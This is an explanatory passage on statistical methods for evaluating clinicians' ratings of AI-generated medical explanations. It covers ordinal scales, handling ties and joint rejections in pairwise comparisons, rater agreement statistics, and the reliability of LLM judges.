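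When scores are close, treating repeated ratings as independent can change the conclusion. If every rater sees every format, this mistake usually hides real differences, because the analysis counts the gap between generous and strict raters as noise. If each rater grades many explanations, it tends to make results look more certain than they are. Suppose five clinicians each score twenty explanations from one method, and two scores from the same clinician have a correlation of 0.2. The 100 scores then give about as precise an average for the method as 21 independent scores would.

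### Same average, different explanations

Fong and colleagues report only averages for the formats they studied, as Wang and colleagues did for the reasons they studied. Averages alone can hide a lot. In an invented example, two methods each produce twenty explanations, and a clinician scores each one from 0 to 3.

| Score | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (not helpful) | 1 | 9 |
| 1 (a little helpful) | 9 | 0 |
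| 2 (helpful) | 9 | 3 |
| 3 (very helpful) | 1 | 8 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Two methods can have the same average score without being equally good for a particular hospital. Suppose method A's explanations are nearly always of some use but rarely impressive, while method B's are either excellent or useless. A hospital might prefer A if doctors have to read every explanation, or B if they can discard a bad one at a glance.

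The tie also depends on the numbers assigned to the grades. If "very helpful" is a big step up from "helpful", and the grades count as 0, 1, 2 and 5, A averages 1.6 and B averages 2.3. If the big step is instead from useless to slightly helpful, and the grades count as 0, 4, 5 and 6, A averages 4.35 and B averages 3.15. All three sets of numbers keep the grades in the same order, and an ordinal scale specifies only the order, so it can't determine which set to use.

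A table with the number of explanations at each grade avoids the problem and takes up four lines. Readers can use it to calculate the average, the share of zeros, or the share that scored at least 2.

### The dispute over averages

Researchers have argued for nearly a century about whether to average ordinal grades. The practical case for averages is that they are easy to understand and standard tests often work well on them. In simulations by Huh and Gim, these tests gave false positives about 5% of the time, as intended, and scales with five or more grades performed almost as well as exact measurements. But Huh and Gim divided the range of opinion into grades of equal width, so their simulations could not test the main objection to averaging, which is that the widths may be unequal.

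Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, showed that averages can produce false alarms, miss real differences and even reverse the order of two groups. Their preferred alternative is ordinal regression. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, explain a common version of it, which assumes that each rater has an underlying opinion on a continuous scale and that cutpoints divide this scale into grades. The opinions follow a bell curve, and a better method shifts the whole curve upwards. In symbols,

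P(score ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ − β)

Here τₖ is the cutpoint above grade k, β is the size of the shift, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. If 10% of the scores are in the lowest grade, the first cutpoint is at −1.28, because 10% of the curve lies below that value. If another 15% are in the next grade, the second cutpoint is at −0.67. The data determine the distances between the cutpoints, so we don't have to assume that the grades are equally wide. In practice, software estimates the cutpoints and the shift together.

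The model can also include a term for each rater's generosity and one for how easy each case is to explain. These terms let researchers analyze repeated ratings without treating them as independent, though five raters provide little information about how much raters vary.

Ordinal models can also be better at detecting differences in the same data. In simulations by Howcroft and Rieser, an ordinal model with 50 rated texts was about as likely to detect a difference as a standard model with 100. The simulated ratings came from an ordinal model, which gave that model an advantage, but its cutpoints came from real ratings. Syiem and Velloso provide weaker evidence from a reanalysis of ratings from a virtual reality experiment, which found two significant effects where the original analysis had found none. They made 27 comparisons, and on average more than one of those would be significant by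 chance.

Standard ordinal regression assumes that methods differ only by a shift in the curve, and the invented example violates this assumption. To go from method A's single zero to method B's nine, the model has to shift the curve down by about 1.5 standard deviations. That would leave fewer than one explanation in a thousand with a score of 3, but method B has eight out of twenty. The two methods differ mainly in how much their explanations vary. Extended models allow for different amounts of variation, but a researcher who looked only at the estimated shift could still miss the wide variation in method B's explanations, which is its most important feature.

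Syiem and Velloso don't settle the dispute for questionnaires that combine many questions, but they report broad agreement that single questions need other methods. Helpfulness scores usually come from single questions, so assuming equal steps between grades is harder to defend for them. Switching to a non-parametric test isn't always enough. The popular Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, subtracts one grade from another before ranking the differences, which also assumes equal steps. Syiem and Velloso found 527 tests in a sample of research on human-computer interaction, and 319 of them made that assumption, including 154 non-parametric tests.

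Researchers should also choose the test before they see the scores, because different tests detect different patterns. *Role of the Proportional Odds Assumption for the Analysis of Ordinal Outcomes* applied two tests to data from the ANGEL-ASPECT stroke trial. An ordinal model gave a p-value of 0.0035, while a test that ignores the order of the outcome grades gave 0.000035. Both results are significant, but in a study with one physician and thirty cases, a similar difference between tests could easily determine whether a new method appears to work.

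## Ranking sets of explanations, with ties and joint rejections

Suppose two physicians score the same two sets of reasons from 0 to 3. The strict one gives them 0 and 1, and the generous one gives them 2 and 3. They disagree about every score but agree that the second set is better. People use scales differently, so researchers often ask which set is better instead of asking for scores.

Ranking removes the effect of how generously each physician scores, which helps most when different physicians see different explanations. If every physician scores both sets, researchers can also remove this effect by subtracting one score from the other. But subtraction, unlike ranking, assumes that the steps between grades are equal.

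Comparisons can also reveal preferences that a coarse scale hides. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an LLM judge tied 59.8% of 7,000 response pairs when it scored each response separately, but only 3.9% when it compared the two directly. It also picked the better response more often with direct comparison.

A ranking alone does not show whether either set is good. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with medical answers from language models. More than 700 clinicians made 26,804 blinded comparisons between answers and rated answers from −2 to +2, where a negative rating meant misleading or unsafe content. The model clinicians preferred most received negative ratings for harmlessness 18.0% of the time, the highest rate among the twelve models in the paper's table. The second-least preferred model received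 them 6.8% of the time.

The models answered different mixes of questions, so these numbers can't show which model is safer. Across all twelve models, preference and failure rate are almost unrelated (rank correlation about 0.06). A figure in the paper gives −0.64, which the table doesn't reproduce.

Within single comparisons, clinicians rarely preferred the answer they rated as less harmless (4.0% of cases) or less accurate (2.1%). Much more often, they gave both answers the same rating (42% of cases for harmlessness and 37% for accuracy), so something other than that rating must have decided the choice. Elhassan and colleagues point to surface features, by which they mean length, clarity and completeness. But completeness is more than a surface feature if the other answer leaves out a warning sign.

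### Forced choice, ties and "neither"

The simplest format is forced choice, in which the rater has to pick a winner. *ProMedical* (2026) uses it in its instructions for an LLM judge, which has to answer A or B when it compares two medical responses. The drawback is that a guess looks the same as a strong preference. In Wang and colleagues' study, the physician ranked the two sets of reasons equally in 8 of 30 cases. With a forced choice, the open-world reasons could have won anywhere from 17 to 25 cases, depending on how the physician guessed.

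With a tie option, clinicians don't have to guess when they see no difference, but a tie can mean either that both responses are good or that both are bad. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), clinicians compared pairs of responses on seven criteria, such as safety and empathy, and the third option was "Both equally good/bad". If clinicians often chose it for safety, a reader couldn't tell whether the responses were safe.

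A third format offers separate choices for the two kinds of tie. On the website that Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *MedArena*, clinicians ask their own questions, read answers from two language models, and choose A, B, "tie" or "neither". The clinicians' comments show why "tie" and "neither" should be separate. One wrote "Both pretty good", while another complained that both models had misread an image of brain tissue, one of them as liver.

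The ten win rates on MedArena's leaderboard average 0.38. They would average about 0.5 if every comparison had a winner, so perhaps a quarter of the votes named no winner. This estimate is rough because some models appeared more often than others and the table omits two. The leaderboard has columns for ratings and win rates but none for "neither", so readers can't tell how many of the votes without a winner were joint rejections rather than ties.

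Recording rejections separately doesn't help if the analysis then merges them with other ties. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) proposes a system for comparing AI agents that operate computers. The system stores "both unacceptable" as a separate answer but treats it as a tie when calculating ratings.

### Three ways to count eight ties

The physician in Wang and colleagues' study preferred the open-world reasons in 17 cases and the closed-world reasons in 5, and the other 8 were ties. Turning these counts into a single win share requires a rule for ties. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three common rules: drop the ties, give each side half a win, or give each side a full win. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, has used half wins, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based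 Chatbots* (2024). Wang and colleagues gave neither set a point for a tie.

| Treatment of ties | Open-world share | Two-sided sign test |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 17 of 22 (77%) | p ≈ 0.017 |
| Split | 21 of 30 (70%) | p ≈ 0.043 |
| Counted as no win | 17 of 30 (57%) | p ≈ 0.58 |

The sign test treats each case as a coin toss and calculates how often a fair coin would give a result at least this lopsided in either direction. With the ties dropped, the calculation is

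p = 2 × [C(22,17) + C(22,18) + … + C(22,22)] / 2²² = 2 × 35,443 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.017

where C(22,17) is the number of ways to choose 17 cases out of 22.

With ties dropped, the test assesses only whether the physician's preferences, when there were any, favoured one set more often than chance would. They probably did. But the test ignores how often the physician had a preference, so a result of 17 to 5 would have the same p-value with 800 ties as with 8.

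Counting ties as no win instead tests whether the open-world reasons win outright in more than half of all cases. With 17 wins out of 30, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 73%, so the result is inconclusive. The p-value of 0.58 is not evidence that the two sets are equally good, because the test uses 15 wins as its baseline. If the sets were equally good and 8 of the 30 cases were ties, each set would win about 11 cases.

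Splitting the ties tests whether the open-world reasons earn more than half of the available points. The 70% is a reasonable summary, but its p-value is only approximate because the test counts the eight ties as four wins and four losses. Only the 22 untied cases could have gone either way, so the standard deviation should be √22/2, or about 2.3 points, instead of √30/2, or about 2.7. With that correction, splitting the ties is the same test as dropping them, because the open-world set is six above chance either way (21 points against 15, or 17 wins against 11). Splitting an odd number of ties would also leave half a win, which the sign test can't handle.

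All three p-values apply only to this one physician.

### Two models of ties

A statistical model can include ties without turning them into wins. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each method a strength. If the open-world reasons have strength a and the closed-world reasons have strength b, the model is

P(open-world wins) = a / (a + b)

This leaves no room for ties. In 1970, Davidson added them as a third outcome:

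P(open-world wins) = a / (a + b + δ√(ab))

P(closed-world wins) = b / (a + b + δ√(ab))

P(tie) = δ√(ab) / (a + b + δ√(ab))

The tie parameter δ controls how common ties are. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, list several properties of this model. When there is a winner, the odds are a to b, the ratio of the two strengths, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Ties are most likely when the strengths are equal, with probability δ/(2 + δ).

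The model is easy to fit by hand with only two methods. The strength ratio a/b is 17/5 = 3.4, and δ is 8/√(17 × 5) ≈ 0.87. Two equally strong sets would therefore tie about 30% of the time.

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, starts from the idea that a judge may not notice a small difference. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*: the judge declares a tie whenever the difference falls below a threshold of perception. The formulas are

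P(open-world wins) = a / (a + θb)

P(closed-world wins) = b / (b + θa)

and the remaining probability goes to ties. A threshold θ of 1 means no ties, and a larger θ means more of them.

We fit this model by setting the first probability to 17/30, which gives a/(θb) = 17/13, and the second to 5/30, which gives θa/b = 5. Multiplying the two equations removes θ and leaves (a/b)² = 5 × 17/13 ≈ 6.54, so the strength ratio a/b is about 2.56 and θ is about 1.96.

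| | Davidson | Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| Strength ratio | 3.4 | 2.56 |
| Tie parameter or threshold | 0.87 | 1.96 |
| Chance of a tie between equally strong sets | 30% | 32% |
| Predicted open-world share under forced choice | 77% | 72% |

Both models reproduce the counts of 17, 5 and 8 exactly. Each has two adjustable numbers to fit two independent proportions, so the counts can't show which model is right. The strength ratios differ because the models treat ties differently. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that Davidson's model separates whether there is a tie from which side wins. In Rao and Kupper's model, the same threshold affects both. It turns weak preferences into ties, which removes a larger share of the weaker set's wins, so the decided cases exaggerate the stronger set's lead.

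If the physician had to choose a winner every time, the two models would predict 77% and 72%, but it would take about 500 choices to tell these apart reliably. A study with thirty cases should therefore name the model when it reports either ratio as a method's strength.

More complex models of ties don't always work better than simple rules. In *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, Davidson's model fitted the data worse than the simple rules, which surprised the researchers. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings did poorly when many comparisons were ties. But in its simulation with five models, the ranking from comparisons still correlated at 0.8 with the ranking from average scores when half the comparisons were ties.

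Both the Davidson and the Rao–Kupper models also assume that ties are most common between methods of similar strength. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using 106,000 comparisons of chatbots. Similarity in strength had almost no effect on how often two chatbots tied. The type of question had more effect. In a sample of 3,000, where GPT-4.1 graded the questions for difficulty and objectivity, ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones.

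Tang and colleagues found that ignoring ties when updating the chatbot ratings they studied made predictions of later results, including ties, 0.5% to 3% more accurate on average. Leaving out the same number of votes at random brought no such gain. For these ratings, the finding contradicts Rao and Kupper's earlier argument that a model without ties wastes information. Ties may still contain information, but more about the question than about the chatbots.

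If clinicians' ties work the same way, some of the eight ties may reflect the cases rather than the reasons, for example because the physician already knew the answer.

### Joint rejection as a result of its own

Seven of the eight ties were joint rejections, and the paper doesn't explain the eighth. The two models can't account for the rejections, because they depend only on the ratio of the strengths. Making both sets of reasons ten times stronger wouldn't change the predictions. The fitted numbers would be the same if the physician had found both sets very helpful in all eight ties.

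Treating rejections as ordinary ties can distort the comparison. Without the seven rejections, the counts are 17 wins, 5 losses and 1 tie. Davidson's strength ratio is still 3.4, but Rao and Kupper's rises from 2.56 to 3.19. In their model, every tie counts as evidence that the two sets are close in strength, but two sets can both be useless for one drug and differ greatly in usefulness for another.

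Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe rejection with a different kind of threshold. A rater rejects both answers if

max(q_A, q_B) < r

where q_A and q_B are the perceived qualities of the answers and r is the lowest quality the rater accepts. This threshold applies to the quality of the better answer, whereas Rao and Kupper's applies to the difference between the two. Making both answers better therefore reduces the number of rejections even if the difference stays the same.

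They applied this idea to Chatbot Arena, where "tie" and "both are bad" are separate buttons. The data contain 1.26 million votes between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs with enough votes in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change.

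The rise also appeared on easy English questions, at 1.30 points a month, so harder questions could explain only part of it. Individual voters became stricter over time, and newcomers were stricter from their first vote, probably because people got used to better chatbots. These voters were members of the public, but clinicians who use AI every day could easily change in the same way.

Rejection rates from different years are therefore hard to compare. Researchers can partly correct for this by including some of the same pairs in every round. If raters reject those pairs more often than before, their standard has probably risen. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu used other pairs to estimate each month's change, the average upward trend for a model fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

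In their results, the additional rejections replaced wins, while the share of ordinary ties stayed the same, so some voters evidently rejected both answers even though they might have preferred one. In Wang and colleagues' study, a stricter physician might have turned some of the 17 wins into rejections, and a more lenient one might have turned rejections into wins by ranking one useless set above another. The form's only instruction was that it was "ok to reject them". It didn't explain what to do if both sets were unhelpful but one was slightly better.

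A better form would offer four answers: A is better, B is better, both are equally helpful, and both are equally unhelpful. It would also set an absolute minimum by asking about each set separately, for example, "Is this good enough to show to a doctor?" The invented results below have the same 17 wins, 5 losses and 8 ties as the real study.

| Good enough to show | Open-world better | Closed-world better | No preference |
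|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the open-world set | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the closed-world set | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither set | 6 | 2 | 7 |

Neither set is good enough in 15 of the 30 cases. Counting only the four answers would give seven joint rejections, because in the other eight cases the physician preferred one bad set to the other. The open-world reasons win 77% of the decided cases but are good enough to show in only 13 of 30 (43%). A researcher choosing between two methods might care most about the win rate, but a hospital deciding whether to use either one needs to know how often the reasons are good enough to show.

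Wang and colleagues could have reported something similar from their existing scores by counting how often each set's best reason scored at least 2. The published footnote still gives a useful estimate of 23% (seven joint rejections in 30 cases), though the true rate for this physician and this type of case could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 41%.

### Rankings of three or more methods

Ranking four methods at once takes less time than comparing all six possible pairs. Singh and colleagues did this with their graduate students and reported each method's average rank, with 4 as the best. Many other studies use 1 for the best, so readers should check the direction. Tied methods usually each get the average of the places they occupy, so two methods tied for first each get 1.5 when 1 is the best rank.

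The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. For n cases and k methods without ties, it calculates

Q = 12n / (k(k + 1)) × Σ (R̄ⱼ − (k + 1)/2)²

where R̄ⱼ is the average rank of method j and (k + 1)/2 is the average that every method would have if there were no differences. A large Q suggests that at least one method differs from the others, but further tests have to determine which one. Singh and colleagues instead used a permutation test, which shuffles the results many times to see how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one.

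Suppose a physician ranks methods A, B and C in ten cases. In six cases the order is A, B, C, and in the other four it is B, C, A. With 1 as the best rank, the average ranks are 1.8 for A, 1.6 for B and 2.6 for C. The Friedman statistic Q is 5.6, which gives a p-value of about 0.06.

B has the best average rank in this example, although the physician preferred A to B in six of the ten cases. Without C, A would have had the better average, 1.4 against 1.6. C changes the result because it ranks between B and A in the other four cases, which puts A third instead of second. A researcher could therefore improve a method's average rank, even by accident, by choosing weak competitors. Reporting the result for every pair makes this visible.

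Counting only first places creates a different problem when two sets are nearly identical. Suppose Wang and colleagues had added a third set, a reworded copy of the open-world reasons. The physician would probably have chosen the closed-world set about as often as before, and the two open-world sets would have shared the rest. But with strengths of 3.4 for each open-world set and 1 for the closed-world set, the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the closed-world set's share of first places would fall from 23% to 13%, as if the copy were a completely new set.

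Ties are also more complicated with three methods, since two or all three can share first place. The model in Firth and colleagues' paper extends Davidson's by giving two-way and three-way ties separate parameters. If every method is compared with every other equally often, the model ranks the methods in the same order as a points system that gives a sole winner 6 points, each method in a two-way tie 3 and each method in a three-way tie 2. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) develops another model for complete rankings. But both models use only comparisons between methods, so neither can show whether any method is good.

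Average ranks have the same limitation. The ranks of four methods always average 2.5, whether all four are excellent or all four are useless. Researchers can address this by having the physician draw a line in each ranking between the methods that are helpful enough and those that aren't, then reporting how often each method ranks above the line.

Preferences can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, even if the physician is consistent within each case. Suppose the order is A, B, C in twenty cases, B, C, A in another twenty, and C, A, B in twenty more. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 40 to 20. A sign test on any of these pairs gives a p-value of about 0.01. But every method has an average rank of 2, so Q is zero and the Friedman test detects no difference.

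A cycle like this could arise if the methods suit different kinds of cases. One might work best for antibiotics, another for heart drugs and the third for allergy drugs. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent a cycle, because it gives each method a single score, and no three scores can each be larger than the next in a circle. Reporting results separately for each kind of case would be more useful than naming an overall winner.

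## Agreement between clinicians, and substitutes for them

A second physician might have reversed some of the 17 wins and 5 losses in Wang and colleagues' study. When a study has several raters, researchers usually use a statistic to summarize how much the raters agree, but agreement on the same ratings can look good on one statistic and poor on another.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two clinicians, A and B, grade the same 100 explanations as 0 (not helpful), 1 (a little helpful) or 2 (helpful).

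| | B gives 0 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| A gives 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| A gives 2 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of explanations that get the same grade from both clinicians, which is 60% here. But two clinicians who graded at random would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

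κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each clinician grades 30% of the explanations as 0, so by chance they would both give a 0 to the same explanation 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Adding 16% for grade 1 and 9% for grade 2 makes the chance agreement 34%. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

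Ordinary kappa treats a 0 against a 2 as no worse than a 0 against a 1. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed disagreement) / (average disagreement expected by chance)

If disagreement is measured as the number of grades between the two clinicians' ratings, the observed average is 0.40 and the average expected by chance is 0.84, so weighted kappa is 0.52. Many researchers square the distance, which raises the chance average to 1.20 and weighted kappa to 0.67. The same 60% agreement can appear in a paper as a kappa of 0.39, 0.52 or 0.67, so a kappa is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the weights. Both sets of weights also assume that the grades are equally spaced.

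Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as weighted kappa, but it estimates chance agreement from all the raters' grades pooled. It works with more than two raters and with missing grades, which is useful because busy clinicians often skip some explanations. In this example, alpha is 0.40 if it ignores the order of the grades and 0.67 if it uses squared distances between grades.

### When most answers are the same

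Kappa can be low even when clinicians agree on most explanations. Suppose two clinicians rate 100 explanations as "helpful" or "not helpful". They both rate the same 90 as helpful and disagree about the other ten, with each rejecting five. They agree 90% of the time, but because each rates 95% of the explanations as helpful, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is −0.05. If they had instead agreed that 45 were helpful and 45 were not, and disagreed about ten, kappa would be 0.80.

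Kappa is negative here because the two clinicians never rejected the same explanation, so their answers provide no evidence that they can recognize a bad one. Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when one answer dominates. AC1 would be 0.89 here, which could wrongly reassure a reader who wants to know whether clinicians catch bad explanations. The counts are more informative than either statistic.

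Real data are usually less extreme. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models sort grading criteria into three types. The models agreed 80% of the time, but because most criteria were of one type, they would have agreed 65% of the time by chance, so kappa was only about 0.43.

### Four specialists and fifty patients

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict whether intensive care patients will die in hospital. Its method breaks a model's internal activity into recurring patterns, and a language model names each pattern, for example "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (oliguria means producing little urine). For each of 50 patients, a language model wrote one explanation from five named patterns and another from 75 single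 measurements that a standard attribution method selected.

Four specialists, each with at least ten years of experience, compared the two explanations for every patient. They judged which one identified clinical concepts better, which was more useful for deciding what to do next, and which was more faithful to the analysis behind it. They didn't know which method was which when they answered the questions about concepts and next steps. GPT-4o, acting as an LLM judge, made the same comparisons. These are the results for the concept question:

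| Rater | Named patterns better | Single measurements better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | 38 | 8 | 4 |
| Clinician 2 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Clinician 3 | 30 | 3 | 17 |
| Clinician 4 | 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Majority of clinicians | 39 | 4 | 7 |
| LLM judge | 33 | 15 | 2 |

The clinician majority and the LLM judge both favoured the named patterns, but the clinicians agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance (Fleiss' kappa = 0.04).

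Yeo and colleagues explain this mainly by the clinicians' different thresholds for calling a tie. They argue that many pairs were close in quality, so a clinician's personal style often decided the answer. They point out that when two clinicians both picked a side, they agreed in 153 of 226 comparisons (68%), ranging from 50% to 87% across the six pairs of clinicians. They also acknowledge some genuine disagreement about borderline cases.

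The published counts don't support this explanation well. If the clinicians had found the same cases close and differed only in how readily they called a tie, their ties should overlap. Clinician 1's four ties would be among Clinician 4's five, and those five would be among Clinician 3's seventeen, making 13 shared ties across the pairs of clinicians. The actual number is 4, because the pairs had a total of 226 comparisons in which both clinicians picked a side, and with no shared ties they would have had 222. Chance alone would produce three or four shared ties. The ties are few, but they give no sign that the clinicians found the same cases close.

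Leaving out the ties doesn't help much either. Clinicians 1 and 3 chose the named patterns in 83% and 91% of the cases where they picked a side, so they would agree about 77% of the time even if both ignored the patient. Across all six pairs, habits like these would produce about 145 agreements in 226 comparisons. The clinicians actually agreed in 153, which gives a kappa of about 0.10.

Clinicians' thresholds for calling a tie matter more for the faithfulness question. Clinician 1 called a tie for 45 of the 50 patients and Clinician 2 never did, so they could agree on at most five patients.

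The four clinicians' general leanings are enough to produce the majority vote of 39 to 4, so the vote is not evidence of strong agreement between them. If each clinician's fifty answers were shuffled at random among the patients, the most common answer would still favour the named patterns about 39 times and the single measurements about 4 times.

The preference can still be real, because kappa would also be close to zero if the named patterns were slightly better for every patient and everything else were noise. Three of the four clinicians had a clear preference, and only Clinician 2's 30 to 20 split could easily be chance. A general preference may be enough to choose between two methods, but these ratings can't be used to identify the patients whose explanations were poor. The preference may also be largely for the names. When Yeo and colleagues removed the patterns' names and descriptions,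 the LLM judge split 24 to 23.

### One rater behind an average

Averages can hide disagreement too. In *TT-XAI*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) had a language model explain why patients with kidney stones would have a long hospital stay, once from the full discharge note and once from the note plus a list of extracted keywords. Three specialists graded short summaries of ten pairs of explanations from 1 to 5 for clarity and usefulness.

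| | Full note | Note plus keywords | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 2.73 | 3.11 | +0.38 |
| Specialist 2 | 1.55 | 3.00 | +1.45 |
| Specialist 3 | 3.45 | 3.33 | −0.12 |
| Average | 2.58 | 3.15 | +0.57 |

The paper describes a "moderate but consistent improvement". But Specialist 2 accounts for about 85% of the gain, and Specialist 3 slightly preferred the explanations without keywords. The average gain for the other two specialists, without Specialist 2, is only 0.13.

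The averages also fail the GRIM check, since ten whole-number grades can't average 2.73. All three averages for the full note are possible with eleven grades (30/11, 17/11 and 38/11), and all three for the keywords are possible with nine (28/9, 27/9 and 30/9). Each specialist would still have graded twenty explanations, so perhaps the researchers counted one keyword explanation under the full note. If Specialist 3 gave that explanation a 5, moving it back would change the averages to 3.3 for the full note and 3.5 for the keywords, reversing that specialist's preference. Specialist 2's gain would stay above one point whatever grade Specialist 2 gave it.

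### A classifier in place of the physician

One way to save clinicians' time is to reuse old ratings. Wood-Doughty and colleagues tried this in 2021 with the physician's ratings of the CAML snippets. The original researchers shared the ratings, but the record of which method had produced which snippet was missing. Wood-Doughty and colleagues therefore rebuilt the methods and assigned each one the snippet it weighted most heavily. In this reconstruction, CAML had 54 informative snippets instead of the published 46, and the CNN had 46 instead of 36.

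The main problem, which complete records would not have solved, was that the physician had never seen any snippets from the new method the researchers wanted to test. They trained a simple classifier on the old ratings to predict whether the physician would have found a snippet informative. It was right 67.2% of the time on snippets it had not seen, but it could learn from other snippets for the same case. When the researchers held out whole cases, accuracy fell to 60.6%. Always answering "not informative" would have been right about 58% of the time, because the physician had found only 42% of the snippets informative.

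This classifier labeled 65 of the new method's 99 snippets as informative, against 48 for the next best method. The difference was statistically significant (p below 0.01), but the test treated the classifier's guesses as if the physician had made them. When the researchers allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the intervals were 39 to 59 for the new method and 34 to 52 for the next best, which overlap heavily.

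A more direct reason for doubt is that the classifier ranked the CNN first, while the original study ranked it last. The classifier was scoring snippets that the physician had rated, after training without the case in question, and it counted 51 of the CNN's snippets as informative.

### Language models as judges

Large language models are much more capable substitutes. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, a language model and human experts graded summaries of patient records, and the model's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the experts' scores. This measure of agreement between numerical scores has a maximum of 1. The model took 22 seconds on average, compared with 600 seconds for the experts.

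LLM judges agree closely with clinicians when the question has a clearly defined answer. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, the judge sorted AI answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether AI models gave in to simulated emergency patients. On that question, a panel of three LLM judges had a kappa of 0.94 to 0.96 with two clinicians, about the same as the clinicians had with each other. But this high agreement did not reveal that the panel never used the category for avoiding the issue, which the clinicians used for 5 and 10 of the 95 conversations.

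Helpfulness is harder to define. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), the judge came within one grade of the clinicians 93% of the time for conversational quality, but only 80% for helpfulness and 79% for safety. Agreement within one grade is a lenient standard, because two people choosing grades from 1 to 5 at random would meet it 52% of the time.

In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) examined what would change if a language model replaced an expert panel. They tested six models that hospitals can run on their own computers on German clinical texts. Even with a model that matched the experts relatively well, 57.2% of the grades and 41.7% of the winners in paired comparisons changed. Some of this disagreement is to be expected, since an individual expert would also differ from the panel at times.

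The judge's errors were also systematic, in that it chose discharge summaries written by people less often than experts did. Experts preferred these summaries in 84.6% of comparisons and called a tie in 8.0%, while the judge preferred them in 66.3% and never called a tie. A judge that never calls a tie would be a poor choice for a study of joint rejection. Depending on the model, judges also reversed 17% to 34% of their choices when the two texts swapped places.

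Pakull and colleagues report that judges differed most from experts where the experts were unanimous, but that finding depends on the measure. They compared the judge's answers with the spread of the experts' answers, so any deviation counts more heavily when all the experts agree. The judges' average distance from the experts' middle grade shrank slightly as the experts agreed more.

A language model and a clinician may reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge whether medical answers left out important information. In one case, a clinician and a model both judged an answer incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the model flagged the omission of conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure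 in pregnancy. Only 24.6% of the shared "incomplete" verdicts had fully matching reasons.

The models were also poor at the task itself. On answers that clinicians had annotated directly, they scored a complete answer above an incomplete one about 49% to 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They did slightly better on a larger data set, reaching up to 66%, but another language model had helped create its reference answers.

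An AI judge that works on one task can fail on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with physicians on five tasks. On a 19-point scale for diagnostic reasoning, physicians' scores were close to each other's 67% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores were close to the physicians' 68% of the time, but the figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were only 30% and 28%. On emergency cases, Claude agreed with physicians slightly more often than they agreed with each other (91% against 88%).

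Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores. Training on 93 scored responses to only two cases raised its agreement with physicians on the 19-point scale from 46% to 61%. On three of the five tasks, it agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other.

This training also shows why percent agreement isn't enough. When the researchers left out a step that balances common and rare scores, the model drifted towards the most common scores. Percent agreement on one task hardly changed, but weighted kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51.

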